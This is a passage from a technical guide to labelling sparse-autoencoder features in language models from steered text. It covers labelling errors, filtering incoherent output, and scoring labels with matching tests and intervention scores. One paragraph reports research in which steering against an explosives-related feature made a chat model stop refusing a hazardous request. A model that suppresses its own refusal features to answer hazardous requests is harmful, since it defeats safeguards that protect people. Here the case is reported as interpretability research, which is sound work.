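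The first difference appears in nine steered texts and one unsteered text, so it becomes the proposed label. The second appears in six steered texts and four unsteered ones, which is hardly a difference. Because the feature activates on "but", the experimenter could easily have accepted the second difference as confirmation of the activation-based label if the explainer had listed only texts from set B.

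If the experimenter has steered text at two strengths, they can add a set C. Running the prompt again with the set names swapped is an easy way to check whether the order of the sets affected the answer.

### Typical errors

An explainer can name the prompt's topic or the model's habits instead of the feature's effect. For one of their prompts, Danilov and colleagues requested a story about the last robot on an abandoned space station. The robots and the loneliness in the stories come from the prompt. The model also calls its robot "Unit 734" whether feature 4,360 is amplified, suppressed or left unchanged. That name isn't in the prompt, so someone reading only the steered stories could mistake it for an effect of the feature. Amplifying the feature actually produces a more immersed style of storytelling.

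Labels that are too general are harder to catch because they are true. In the late layer, the tags for features active in the Assistant setting include "casual", "expressive" and "enthusiastic", each used for two different features. Danilov and colleagues chose these tags by hand to sort features into classes, and short tags are fine for that, but someone who wants to steer the model would need to know how the two "casual" features differ. The SAE may have split one concept across both, or the tag may be too broad for either. The obvious next step is to give the explainer steered text from both features and ask how they differ.

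A label can also be specific but describe the wrong property of the text. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature whose first label was about knowledge and understanding of technology. The label omitted that the activating passages were in informal French. That label was based on activations, but an explainer could make the same mistake with steered text by summarising the subject and overlooking the language.

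The most serious error is to give a meaningful label to noise. Some random directions passed the retention rule and received labels such as "grounded", "melancholic" and "burdens". These labels may describe the texts well enough, but a random direction has no meaning to capture. Asking a model to revise a label can also make the label worse. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had a model revise its label for a feature it had first described as medical research terms. After two rounds, the label covered pharmacology, geometry, complex noun phrases and Spanish word forms. All of the revised labels ranked below the original.

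Language models also misread numbers that contradict their conclusions. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the SAE feature that best matched a given concept. Claude Opus 5, looking for a Portuguese feature, submitted one that had activated more strongly on the English translation of a sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a clinical symptoms feature, chose one that activated at 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible in its report. Both agents designed the right comparison but misjudged the result. It is therefore safer for a program to do the counting and apply the threshold.

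### Agents that steer as one tool among several

An experimenter can also let an agent run experiments and revise its label, instead of calling the explainer once. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent has one component that searches for features and another that explains them. The second proposes a label, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and measures the activations. It then scores the label on seven measures and revises it. If several quite different labels do equally well, it reports all of them. Steering is available on request but doesn't affect the ranking by default, so InterpAgent's labels are activation-based.

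Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that revision improves labels, but their results show that the best of several attempts often beats the first, which would be true even if the revisions were no better on average. Each original label competed with up to four revised ones, and picking one of the five at random would favour a revised label 80% of the time. A revised label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 64% with GPT-4o mini, and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which was tested on only 60 features. In a comparison using GPT-4o mini, the agent used about 16,900 tokens per feature, compared with 727 for a single label.

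Steering added information in two of the case studies. In the first, the agent had labelled a feature as Spanish or Hispanic language and cultural cues. Without steering, Gemma-2-2B continued "Hello, my name is" with Michael, a student at the University of Iowa. With the feature amplified, the name became Carlos and the university was in Costa Rica, though the text stayed in English. In the chat version of the model, the same intervention changed a holiday recommendation from Italy to "España" and mixed Spanish into a list of recipes. The activating text could suggest both language and culture, but only steering could show that the feature promotes both, in both versions of the model. This evidence comes from only three prompts, all tested at one steering strength.

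The other case began with a request for a feature related to explosives. The agent found a candidate by comparing feature activity on hazardous and harmless prompts, then steered the chat model against it. The model stopped refusing one hazardous request but still answered harmless questions normally and refused an unrelated illicit request. A label based on activity would be "hazardous content". The steering result suggests that the feature also contributes to refusal, although one request is thin evidence.

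In both cases the agent had chosen the feature before anyone steered it, and the steered text served to check or extend an existing interpretation. In contrast, steerinterp starts from the steered text. An agent with a steering tool may also rarely use it, as the section on comparing labels describes.

Tan and colleagues tested agents that could measure features' activations but not steer with them. The researchers steered with the features after the agents had submitted them. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that separate the concept from other text, close to the 98.9 of a reference set chosen by experts. For steering, a judge rated how strongly the concept appeared in the output, and the score was the gain over the rating for unsteered text or for text steered in a random direction, whichever was higher. The best agent scored 31.5 and the reference set 57.8. Part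 of this gap may come from the steering strengths, which the researchers set differently for the two. But several of the features submitted for Portuguese produced no Portuguese, which a few steered sentences would have revealed before the agents submitted them.

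## Dealing with incoherent text

Amplifying a feature often makes the generated text incoherent, and an explainer can't find a theme in text it can't read. Some incoherence is easy to spot, such as a single word repeated forty times. Other incoherent text is still grammatical, and the explainer may describe the incoherence as if it were the feature's effect. The experimenter also has to work out whether the amplification was too strong or the feature has no readable effect at any strength.

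### Forms of damage

The simplest form of incoherent text is one word repeated. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov amplified a feature that promotes words for hair. At a high strength, the model continued "She saw a" with "hair" repeated over and over. An explainer would label this feature "hair", which happens to be right, but the text can't show whether the feature makes the model write about hair or only makes one token the most likely.

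Repetition can also be a looped phrase or a chain of words separated by commas. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, amplified a feature in the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and got strings such as "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". The words look like parts of a disclaimer that the unsteered model often gives, so a label such as "denies having feelings" would describe the model's usual behavior instead of the feature's effect.

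Placeholder text keeps the layout of an answer but loses the content. One of Qwen's recipes was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and had its level listed as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". An explainer used to find a theme in such text might output "product codes" or "technical specifications".

Damage is hardest to notice when each sentence reads normally but the same few words keep recurring throughout the text. The explainer will probably label the feature with the topic of those words and leave out the shrunken vocabulary.

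### Too much strength or too little effect

Lowering the strength fixes some broken text. With the hair feature at a moderate strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* contrasts this with a feature in layer 8 that is active on "primary". At a low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, and at a medium strength, it wrote about a teacher. At a high strength, it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

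At lower strengths, only the hair feature produces readable sentences on its theme. The other feature's apparent theme, "school", is just the word that tends to follow "primary". An explainer that read only the high-strength texts would miss this difference and label the two features "hair" and "school" with equal confidence.

The researchers count the sentence about the teacher as showing no steering effect. That may be too strict, since a teacher could be a faint sign of a school theme. It would probably take about a dozen more sentences generated at the same strength to tell.

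### Input and output scores

The researchers turned this contrast into two scores. Both start from ℓ, the 20 tokens that score highest when the decoder direction goes through the model's last step, as in VocabProj. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens, *T*, that are also in ℓ:

$$S_{\mathrm{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T : t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature promotes the tokens in ℓ. The experimenter runs the model on the prompt "In my experience," and finds the token in ℓ that ranks highest among all next-token candidates. If that token has rank *r* and probability *p*, and the vocabulary has |*V*| tokens, then

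$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

Because the vocabulary has hundreds of thousands of tokens, the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so the score is roughly the probability of the highest-ranked listed token under steering. The hair feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, while the "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005.

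*SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports input and output scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reverses in the last third, and few features score high on both. The features that do often promote a word that goes with their top token. Amplifying one feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "the lenses of the lenses", and a labeller reading that text could easily label the feature "eyewear".

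To test the output score as a filter, the researchers generated 50 texts of up to 20 tokens per feature and counted the tokens from ℓ in each. Across all features, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text. About 60% of features had an output score below 0.01, and removing them raised the average by around 0.4. A threshold of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, because the score and the outcome both depend on the 20 tokens in ℓ.

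The test on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is better evidence because a language model judged the texts. It gave each text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, and the researchers combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean.

| Steering with SAE features in Gemma-2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
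| The researchers' own run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same run, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with the researchers' own unfiltered run. The paper's figure of a two- to threefold gain comes from comparing the filtered features with AxBench's published scores. Activation patterns alone are a poor guide here, as they were for the agents that Tan and colleagues tested.

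### Screening before generation

Computing the output score takes one short run per feature and requires no activating text. This took about six seconds per feature on one GPU, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 27 hours. An experimenter can compute the scores before generating any text and start with the highest-scoring features.

A low score should lower a feature's priority without ruling it out. The score depends on only 20 particular tokens right after one prompt, so it can miss the same effects that a token list misses. Layer 9 of Gemma-3-4B-IT is in the first half of the model, and output scores in that half of Gemma-2 were usually close to zero. Yet a quarter of the 108 features that Danilov and colleagues kept at layer 9 made the text more vivid and literary. None of the random directions that passed the same test at that layer had that effect. A screen based on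 token lists might have discarded many of these features.

The SAE's decoder weights may also help predict how much strength a feature needs. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest strength at which a feature raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose decoder directions lie close to many others usually needed less strength. The rank correlation between closeness and required strength ranged from −0.29 to −0.55 in Gemma-2, except at the deepest layer tested in the 2B model, where it disappeared. Amplifying an isolated feature may therefore make the text incoherent before the feature's effect is visible. The study measured only refusal, so its result is a reason to test isolated features at more strengths rather than skip them.

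### A theme that changes with strength

Even when a feature clearly affects the text, the theme can depend on how strongly the feature is amplified. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature they labelled "AI self-disclaimer", which activated most strongly on answers that often opened by denying personal thoughts or emotions. They then added its decoder direction at several strengths while the model answered eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each.

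| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers with loops or almost no text | Lexical diversity relative to baseline | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3% | 10% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 73% | 0% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 88% | 0% | 1.00 | 93% |
| +500 | 34% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2% | 0.16 | 0% |

Disclaimers fell from 88% to 34% when the feature was amplified at +500, although they should have stayed common if the label described the feature's effect. The model claimed to be "deep in contemplation and introspection", and introspective words rose from 0.6 to 15.2 per 100 words. At +1000, the model looped on the same vocabulary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the original label describes how the model writes when the feature is at its usual level, and that the model writes in a different voice at a higher level.

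They also had a language model label the feature from steered text, which few studies have done. Claude Opus 4.7 read 12 texts generated at +500 from six prompts, including a request for a soup recipe and one for help with a flat tyre. It was not told that the texts were steered. Two separate runs produced the identical label "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". Labels based on four strongly activating texts mentioned introspective reflection but not that it was applied to any topic.

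The comparison is less informative than it looks because the activating texts all came from introspective prompts, so no reader could have seen the framing spread to recipes. The labeller also had no unsteered answers to compare with. Only 12 of the 96 identity answers at +500 were intact, so "contemplation" may partly describe a model repeating a few words. For this feature, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested no strength between 0 and +500, the range someone writing a label would examine next.

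The cleaner example comes from Gemma-2-2B-it, where steering against a similar feature, at −200, made the model speak as "we" in every answer, up from 6%. Lexical diversity stayed at 0.98 of the baseline, and 89% of the answers were intact. The "we" voice often appeared alongside disclaimers, which remained in 61% of the answers. Amplifying the feature to +200 left the share of answers with disclaimers at 97% and never produced the "we" voice, so the amplified text gave no reason to change the label.

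Two features are too few to show how often this happens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 12,000 generations to screen the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished typical introspective answers from other text, and confirmed no other case. They don't take this as evidence that such changes are rare, because Qwen's text was already badly damaged at the strengths that changed its style.

### Damage that loop detectors miss

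The table also shows why a loop detector is not enough. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen first used three rules typical of the field, which flagged a text if it was shorter than 20 characters, repeated one word at least six times in a row, or repeated one character at least 21 times in a row. At +500 these rules flagged nothing, although seven in eight answers were damaged.

Lexical diversity catches much of what the rules miss. The type-token ratio of a text is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The word "broken" forty times has a ratio of 1/40, or 0.025. The diversity figure for a set of texts is

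$$D=\frac{\text{mean type-token ratio of the steered texts}}{\text{mean type-token ratio of the unsteered texts}},$$

with the same prompts in both sets. The texts should also be about equally long, since the ratio falls naturally as a text grows. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call a text intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and has a ratio of at least 0.60.

The gap was largest when they amplified three features together and asked for practical instructions. Diversity fell to 0.35 times the baseline and no text was intact, but the loop rules again flagged nothing. Amplification doesn't always reduce diversity. Amplifying a feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct brought its theme into at least half of the practical answers to each prompt, while diversity stayed at 1.09 times the baseline.

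Diversity can't replace the loop rules, because text can be broken and still varied. When the researchers suppressed one set of three Qwen features, the rules flagged 54% of the texts, but diversity was 1.17 times the baseline. The cutoff for counting a text as intact also has to suit the kind of text, because recipes and instructions repeat phrases in their lists even without steering. In one set of practical answers, only 16% counted as intact, although diversity was 0.92 times the baseline. Nobody has yet checked these thresholds against human ratings.

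### Placeholder text and random directions

If a random vector of the same size damages text in the same way, the damage is not evidence of what the feature represents. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this with the disclaimer feature and two others, for philosophy of mind and for wonder. When they suppressed all three together at −500, a detector flagged placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions. They then steered with 50 random directions, at a strength that distorted the residual stream by about the same amount. The detector flagged only 6 of 2,400 completions, and three of those were flagged for ordinary phrases such as "fiscal year (FY)".

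Which features are suppressed seems to matter, not only how many. Suppressing five other sets of three features, with the same combined size, gave no placeholder text in 360 completions. However, six of the seven placeholder texts came from two prompts, for the recipe and the tyre, so they are not seven independent results.

The random directions also damaged the text in other ways. The loop rules flagged 8.5% of their texts, and diversity fell to 0.65 of the baseline. Suppressing only the philosophy feature, at the same level of distortion, lowered diversity to 0.65 as well, so a general loss of diversity is not evidence of what a feature does.

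The contrast between features and random directions also appeared in the other two models. In Gemma, amplifying three features together broke 58% of practical answers, compared with 1.7% for random directions of matching size. In Llama, suppressing three features broke 21%, suppressing one at a matching size broke 12.5%, and random directions broke none. The difference between three features and one is too small to rely on with 24 texts each.

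Most of these experiments involve groups of features, often suppressing them, whereas a steered-text label comes from amplifying a single feature. The experiments justify checking random directions when the damage itself looks meaningful, but not labelling a feature from incoherent text.

### Likelihood as a filter

Another way to detect broken text is to ask how probable it is for the unsteered model. For a text of *n* tokens, the usual measure is the average negative log-likelihood,

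$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}),$$

where the probabilities also take the prompt into account. A high value means the unsteered model finds the text surprising. Gibberish is surprising, but so is a genuine change of style, and repetition becomes easy to predict once it has started.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had planned to reject any set of texts with an NLL of more than twice the baseline. The rule accepted the comma-separated word chains, which had an NLL of 0.41 compared with a baseline of 0.33, although their type-token ratio was only 0.09. It rejected the contemplative answers, which had an NLL of 6.8 times the baseline. The researchers conclude that the filter works backwards, since it accepts broken text and rejects a real change.

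Their evidence is stronger for the wrongly accepted texts than for the wrongly rejected ones, because most of the contemplative answers were damaged, and so was the only other set that had changed as much and failed the rule. The filter also usefully flagged the placeholder text, whose NLL was 4.4 times the baseline. Likelihood can help identify texts worth reading, but it shouldn't be used to decide which texts the explainer sees.

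A very lenient cutoff does less harm. Khan and colleagues discard text only when its average NLL exceeds 5, so the contemplative answers, at about 2.2, would pass. They also discard texts that have fewer than five tokens or repeat a token more than 15 times in a row. None of these rules would detect a shrunken vocabulary.

### A filtering procedure

The experimenter should decide what counts as incoherent before reading any steered text. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a text incoherent because it doesn't fit the label they are starting to form.

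1. Write down the loop rules, the diversity threshold, the largest acceptable share of discarded texts and the lowest strength to try.
2. Apply the same measurements to the unsteered baseline, which shows how often the rules flag ordinary text.
3. Compute *D* for the steered set. A threshold of 0.8 is a reasonable start, since the clearly intact sets above are at 0.94 or higher and the badly damaged ones mostly at 0.65 or lower.
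4. If *D* is below the threshold, or the rules flag more than a quarter of the texts, lower the strength and generate the whole set again. Replacing only the broken texts would mix strengths and favour prompts that break easily.
5. At the final strength, discard the texts that the rules flag, along with the unsteered texts paired with them.
6. Read a few of the discarded texts, and report how many there were for each prompt and strength.

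The thresholds in steps 3 and 4 are judgements, so they are worth trying on a few features first. Varied nonsense can pass all the measurements, so the explainer should still list any unreadable text.

### The bias from discarding

Discarding incoherent texts changes the measured share of texts with a theme if those texts become incoherent more or less often than the others. Suppose 12 of 20 steered texts would contain complaints if all of them were readable, but six of those 12 collapse into loops of "broken". The explainer then receives 14 texts, six of which contain complaints, so the share is 43% instead of 60%. If only texts without complaints had collapsed, the share would have been too high.

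The experimenter can at least give limits for the share of texts that show the theme. If the experimenter discards *d* of *n* texts under the rules and *k* of the readable ones show the theme, the true share is between *k*/*n* and (*k* + *d*)/*n*. Of the 12 steered texts in the earlier example, nine contained complaints and one was unreadable, so the share was between 75% and 83%.

Discarding a larger share of the texts can greatly affect the measured rate. Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 and calculated refusal rates from the rest. If 76 of 100 texts remain and the model refuses in 19 of them, the reported rate is 25%, but the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 19% to 43%, depending on how many of the discarded texts were refusals. That range is wider than the 10-point rise they count as an effect.

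Danilov and colleagues avoid inflated rates by counting broken texts as texts without the effect. Three broken texts out of 12 are then enough to make a group fail their 10-text rule. This cautious choice works reasonably well when few texts break, as in their study, where fewer than two in ten did. If more texts broke, it would exclude strong features whose texts might have been readable at a lower strength.

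Discarding incoherent text can also bias the label's wording. If steering makes the stories incoherent but not the opinion pieces, the explainer reads only first-person complaints and may label the feature "personal grievances". If the unsteered stories stay in the baseline, it may also report that steering reduces storytelling. Dropping the baseline texts paired with the discarded stories prevents the error about storytelling, and the counts per prompt reveal the bias towards complaints.

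Some features have effects that resemble damage. One feature in the study by Danilov and colleagues makes the model write like a child, and an elf describes her "very, very long nose". Such writing uses fewer different words, so a rule that discards text with little variety may discard it even though it is readable. A feature that promotes song lyrics or lists would carry the same risk. The experimenter can guard against this only by reading some of the discarded texts and, if they are readable, should change the rule and reapply it to every feature.

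### When to leave a feature unlabelled

"No common theme" is sometimes the right final answer from the explainer. It is right when the steered text looks like the baseline at every strength until it becomes incoherent, when a theme appears only in incoherent text, or when too many texts are incoherent at every strength that has a visible effect. Danilov and colleagues use a class called Indistinct for features whose effects are weak or vary too much between prompt types, which is better than inventing a label to cover all the effects.

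The record should give the range tested, because a feature with no visible effect within that range may still have one. Khan and colleagues found that 46 of 100 features in layer 36 of Gemma-2 9B did not raise refusals by 10 points at any positive strength up to 20, although all of them had passed a check for an effect on the output. Steering the same features to −20 lowered refusals substantially. A catalogue entry such as "No consistent theme on 12 neutral prompts at clamp values from 10 to 40" is useful because someone can later test the feature on other prompts.

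The feature can keep its activation-based label. For the feature active on "primary", that label correctly describes the input, and the experimenter can add that amplifying the feature produced no clear theme before the text collapsed into "school".

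## Testing the label on new steered text

A label will nearly always fit the steered texts that the explainer read, because the explainer wrote it to fit them. Suppose that three of the 12 texts for feature 20,518 mention kettles and two mention toasters. The explainer might then choose the label "complaints about kitchen appliances", and a judge reading the same texts would probably accept it. That label fails on new steered text in which the model complains about boots, sensors and a suitcase, while "complaints about faulty goods" passes.

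### What has to be new

The test needs new prompts, because new samples from the old ones would seem to confirm anything in the label that came from those prompts. The simplest precaution is to split the list of prompts before generating anything, with every kind of prompt in both parts. In their work on interventions, Paulo and colleagues used a similar split of 40 passages per feature, with 10 for writing the label and 30 for the test.

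The steering strength should stay the same, since a label can be right at one strength and wrong at another. The judge should ideally be a different model from the explainer, because two copies of one model tend to misread a text in the same way. Published tests often use one model, or versions of it, for both jobs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote and judged labels with GPT-4o mini, and Paulo and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

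If a label fails and the experimenter rewrites it after looking at the test texts, the new label needs to be tested on another fresh set of texts.

### The matching test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a label by asking a judge to match it to the right set of texts:

1. The model continues three openings, "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:", for up to 25 tokens each, with the target feature clamped.
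2. It does this at four clamp values, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 texts.
3. It writes 12 more texts for each of two random features, from the same openings.
4. The judge reads the label and the three sets, and has to name the set that fits.

The label passes if the judge names the target feature's set. A judge that guesses will be right one time in three.

One of their features is labelled "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With positive clamps, the model wrote about an opioid epidemic, a plague of flies in a restaurant and an invasion of worms in a barn. With negative clamps, it wrote about films from the 1990s, job hunting and software instructions. Only the positively clamped half of the set shows the theme, and the judge has to ignore the rest. If a label is meant to describe only what amplification does, it is better to test it on amplified texts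 alone.

To check the judge, three graduate students did the same matching task for 100 features. A statistical test compared GPT-4o mini with each student in turn and supported using the model in place of the students (*p* = 0.03), although the test gave the model an allowance of 0.15. This is reasonable evidence that the judge picks sets about as well as a person would, but not that picking the right set is a demanding test of a label.

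### How token-list labels did

The table gives the percentage of labels that passed, with 95% intervals. The MLP rows are for SAEs trained on the output of the model's feed-forward layers instead of the residual stream.

| SAE features | Activation-based | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 ± 2.2 | 56.5 ± 2.2 | 54.9 ± 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6 ± 2.9 | 48.2 ± 2.9 | 53.1 ± 2.9 |
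| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 ± 2.3 | 42.8 ± 2.3 | 43.4 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0 ± 2.8 | 38.3 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 2.8 |

None of these labels is a summary of generated text. The explainer read activating passages or lists of tokens.

In Gemma's residual stream, both kinds of token-list label scored higher than the activation-based ones, and the intervals are too narrow to account for the difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report the same advantage for Llama's residual stream and for neurons in its chat version. The other three rows are less clear because most of the differences are small enough to be noise, and VocabProj did slightly worse than activation-based labels in two of those rows. Activation-based labels for GPT-2's MLP features did no better than guessing.

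Correcting for guesses makes the scores easier to interpret. If the judge recognises a share *q* of the features and guesses on the rest, the pass rate is

$$s = q + \frac{1-q}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{3s-1}{2}.$$

For Gemma's residual stream, *q* is about 24% with activation-based labels, 35% with VocabProj and 32% with TokenChange.

For Gemma-2, labels that combined all three methods scored 6 to 10 points higher than labels from the best single method, and pass rates for residual features reached about 66%, which corresponds to a *q* of 49%. Joining the three methods' labels gave the best results. The researchers suggest that the format makes these labels easier for a judge to match. But a joined label also has three chances to match, and the test doesn't penalize the parts that fit nothing.

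The researchers also had six graduate students rate labels for 100 Gemma features directly. VocabProj labels again described the effect on output better than activation-based ones, but by less than the matching test had suggested. The researchers think the gap was smaller because people struggle to notice subtle changes spread over many texts. That is plausible, but the matching test would also show a larger gap if its judge looked for keywords.

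### The intervention score

A pass or a fail says little about how well a label fits. Paulo and colleagues measure the fit on a continuous scale, by how much more probable the label becomes after steered text than after unsteered text:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z\mid i)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z\mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *i* is a steered continuation, *g* is an unsteered one and *z* is the label. A language model acts as the scorer. Its input is the passage followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and *p* is the probability it assigns to the label as the next words. In practice the researchers generate one steered and one unsteered text per prompt, each with up to eight new tokens.

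The table works through three new prompts for feature 20,518. All the log-probabilities are invented.

| Prompt | "Complaints about faulty goods", steered | The same label, unsteered | "Everyday life", steered | The same label, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My neighbour" | −9.2 | −13.1 | −8.0 | −8.3 |
| "At work," | −10.4 | −12.6 | −8.1 | −8.2 |
| "The report covers" | −12.0 | −12.3 | −9.5 | −9.4 |

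For the first label the differences are 3.9, 2.2 and 0.3, so *S* is about 2.1. Steering makes the label roughly eight times as probable, since $e^{2.1}\approx 8$. The vague label, "everyday life", is more probable than the specific one after every steered text, but it scores only 0.1 because it is almost as probable after unsteered text. Subtracting the unsteered value keeps it from outscoring the specific label. The first label's difference of 0.3 suggests that the feature hardly affects the opening of a report.

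The score is only meaningful at a fixed steering strength. If the experimenter clamps the feature so high that the model writes "broken" repeatedly, the log-probability of the label "the word broken" might rise from −12 to −2, giving a score of 10. Any feature can score well if the intervention is strong enough to make the output easy to predict. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the steering of every feature to the same KL divergence before comparing scores.

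One weakness of the score is that it depends on the label's length. A label's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each extra word that steering makes more likely raises the score. "Complaints about faulty goods, such as zips and kettles" could score higher than the shorter label without being a better description. The researchers acknowledge that their scores don't adjust for length.

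Their labels also came from tokens instead of generated text. The explainer saw 10 prompts, each with the next tokens whose probability the intervention raised most, and summarised what the feature promotes. The researchers chose this method to keep the explainer's prompt short and precise. The labels in their examples are typically single words, such as "numbers".

At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, these labels scored higher than labels shuffled between features. The SAE's features also scored higher than those of a randomly initialised SAE, especially under stronger interventions. Both comparisons are good evidence that the score measures something real about a feature and its label.

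Paulo and colleagues then compared the intervention scores with fuzzing scores, which test activation-based labels by asking a judge whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones the label describes. The correlation was slightly negative, and it mostly disappeared in the early layers and in layer 41. It suggests that features which are hard to describe from their inputs can be a little easier to describe from their effects. For example, one feature promotes words about reputation, but a judge using its activation-based label could tell activating passages from others with an accuracy of only about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. The correlation doesn't show that a label which does well on one test does badly on the other, because each feature had a different label for each test.

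### Faithfulness in FADE

A simpler score is the share of steered texts that show the labelled concept, minus the share without steering. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a set of four tests for feature labels, use a version of this for the one test that concerns output, which they call faithfulness. The model continues 50 random passages from a corpus for 30 tokens each. It does so with the feature at −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50 times its maximum activation, and a judge rates the continuations for the concept. If **R** lists the share of texts with the concept at each setting, and $R_0$ is the share with the feature at zero, then

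$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{\max\big(\max(\mathbf{R})-R_0,\;0\big)}{1-R_0}.$$

Suppose 10% of the texts contain complaints with the feature at zero and 46% do at the best setting. The score is 0.36/0.90, or 0.40. A score of 1 would mean that some setting produces complaints in every text.

Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B. Labels that listed the ten words the feature's decoder direction promotes most scored 0.29 on average, while three kinds of label based on activating text averaged 0.21. This agrees with the matching test on the same model. Again, none of the labels summarised generated text.

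By default, the faithfulness test runs only if the label has scored at least 0.5 on two tests of what activates the feature. This may exclude a steered-text label that correctly describes the feature's output but not its input, even though features whose outputs differ from their inputs are the best reason to write such labels. Because of the threshold, the averages for different kinds of label may also come from different features. The threshold is adjustable and should be zero when testing steered-text labels.

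Taking the best of seven settings also inflates the score. If a concept appears in 10% of texts whatever the setting, chance differences between the seven groups of 50 texts produce an average score between 0.06 and 0.07. Puri and colleagues point out that they don't check whether the steered text is grammatical or makes sense, and much of the text generated at 50 times the maximum activation may be neither grammatical nor coherent.

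The experimenter can avoid both problems by choosing the steering strength in advance, filtering the texts as described in the section on incoherent text, and reporting the plain difference between the steered and unsteered rates. If a judge finds complaints in 14 of 20 new steered texts and 1 of 20 unsteered ones, the score is 65 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 22 points.

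A cheap judge model adds rating errors of its own. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's ratings of ordinary passages with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two models agreed on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as showing no sign of the concept and 79% of those it rated as showing the concept clearly, but only 45% of those it rated as showing it partially. Steered text often shows a concept only partially, so a sample of the ratings is worth checking by hand.

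### The matching test in SAEExplainer

*SAEExplainer* trains a model to write labels from a feature's decoder direction and reuses the matching test to compare these labels with Neuronpedia's. It presents the three sets of texts in random order, so favouring whichever set comes first doesn't help the judge. The judge is GPT-5.4 mini, and each figure below is the percentage of 300 features, none of them used in training, whose label passed.

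| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 31 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 69.0 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B, layer 10 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B, layer 22 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 38.3 |

The trained model usually scores higher, but with 300 features, each score has a margin of error of about 5 points. At layer 15 of Llama, it scored 6.0 points higher than the GPT-5 labels in a paired comparison (95% interval 0 to 12, *p* = 0.058). Training the model four times on different samples of features gave scores between 67 and 71 on another Gemma layer. At layer 22 of Gemma-2 27B, even the best labels scored only a few points above chance.

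Neuronpedia's default labels passed 57% to 69% of the time in the two smaller models here, compared with 49% for the activation-based labels in Gemma-2 2B. The models and layers differ, and a stronger judge may also detect matches that GPT-4o mini missed. Pass rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if the judge and the steered texts are the same.

The effect of depth also depends on the kind of label. *SAEExplainer* reports output scores for five layers of Gemma-2 9B, with the lowest in the deepest layer. In the same model, Paulo and colleagues found higher intervention scores in later layers. The first study trained its labeller on activation-based labels and rewarded it for labels that helped activate the feature, while the second based its labels on the tokens the feature promotes. The results probably differ because what activates a late feature is often a poor guide to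 its effect on the output.

In these four studies, no explainer wrote its labels from steered text. Labels written this way would probably do well, since the test uses the same kind of text, but the published scores can't confirm this.

### Labels that pass too easily

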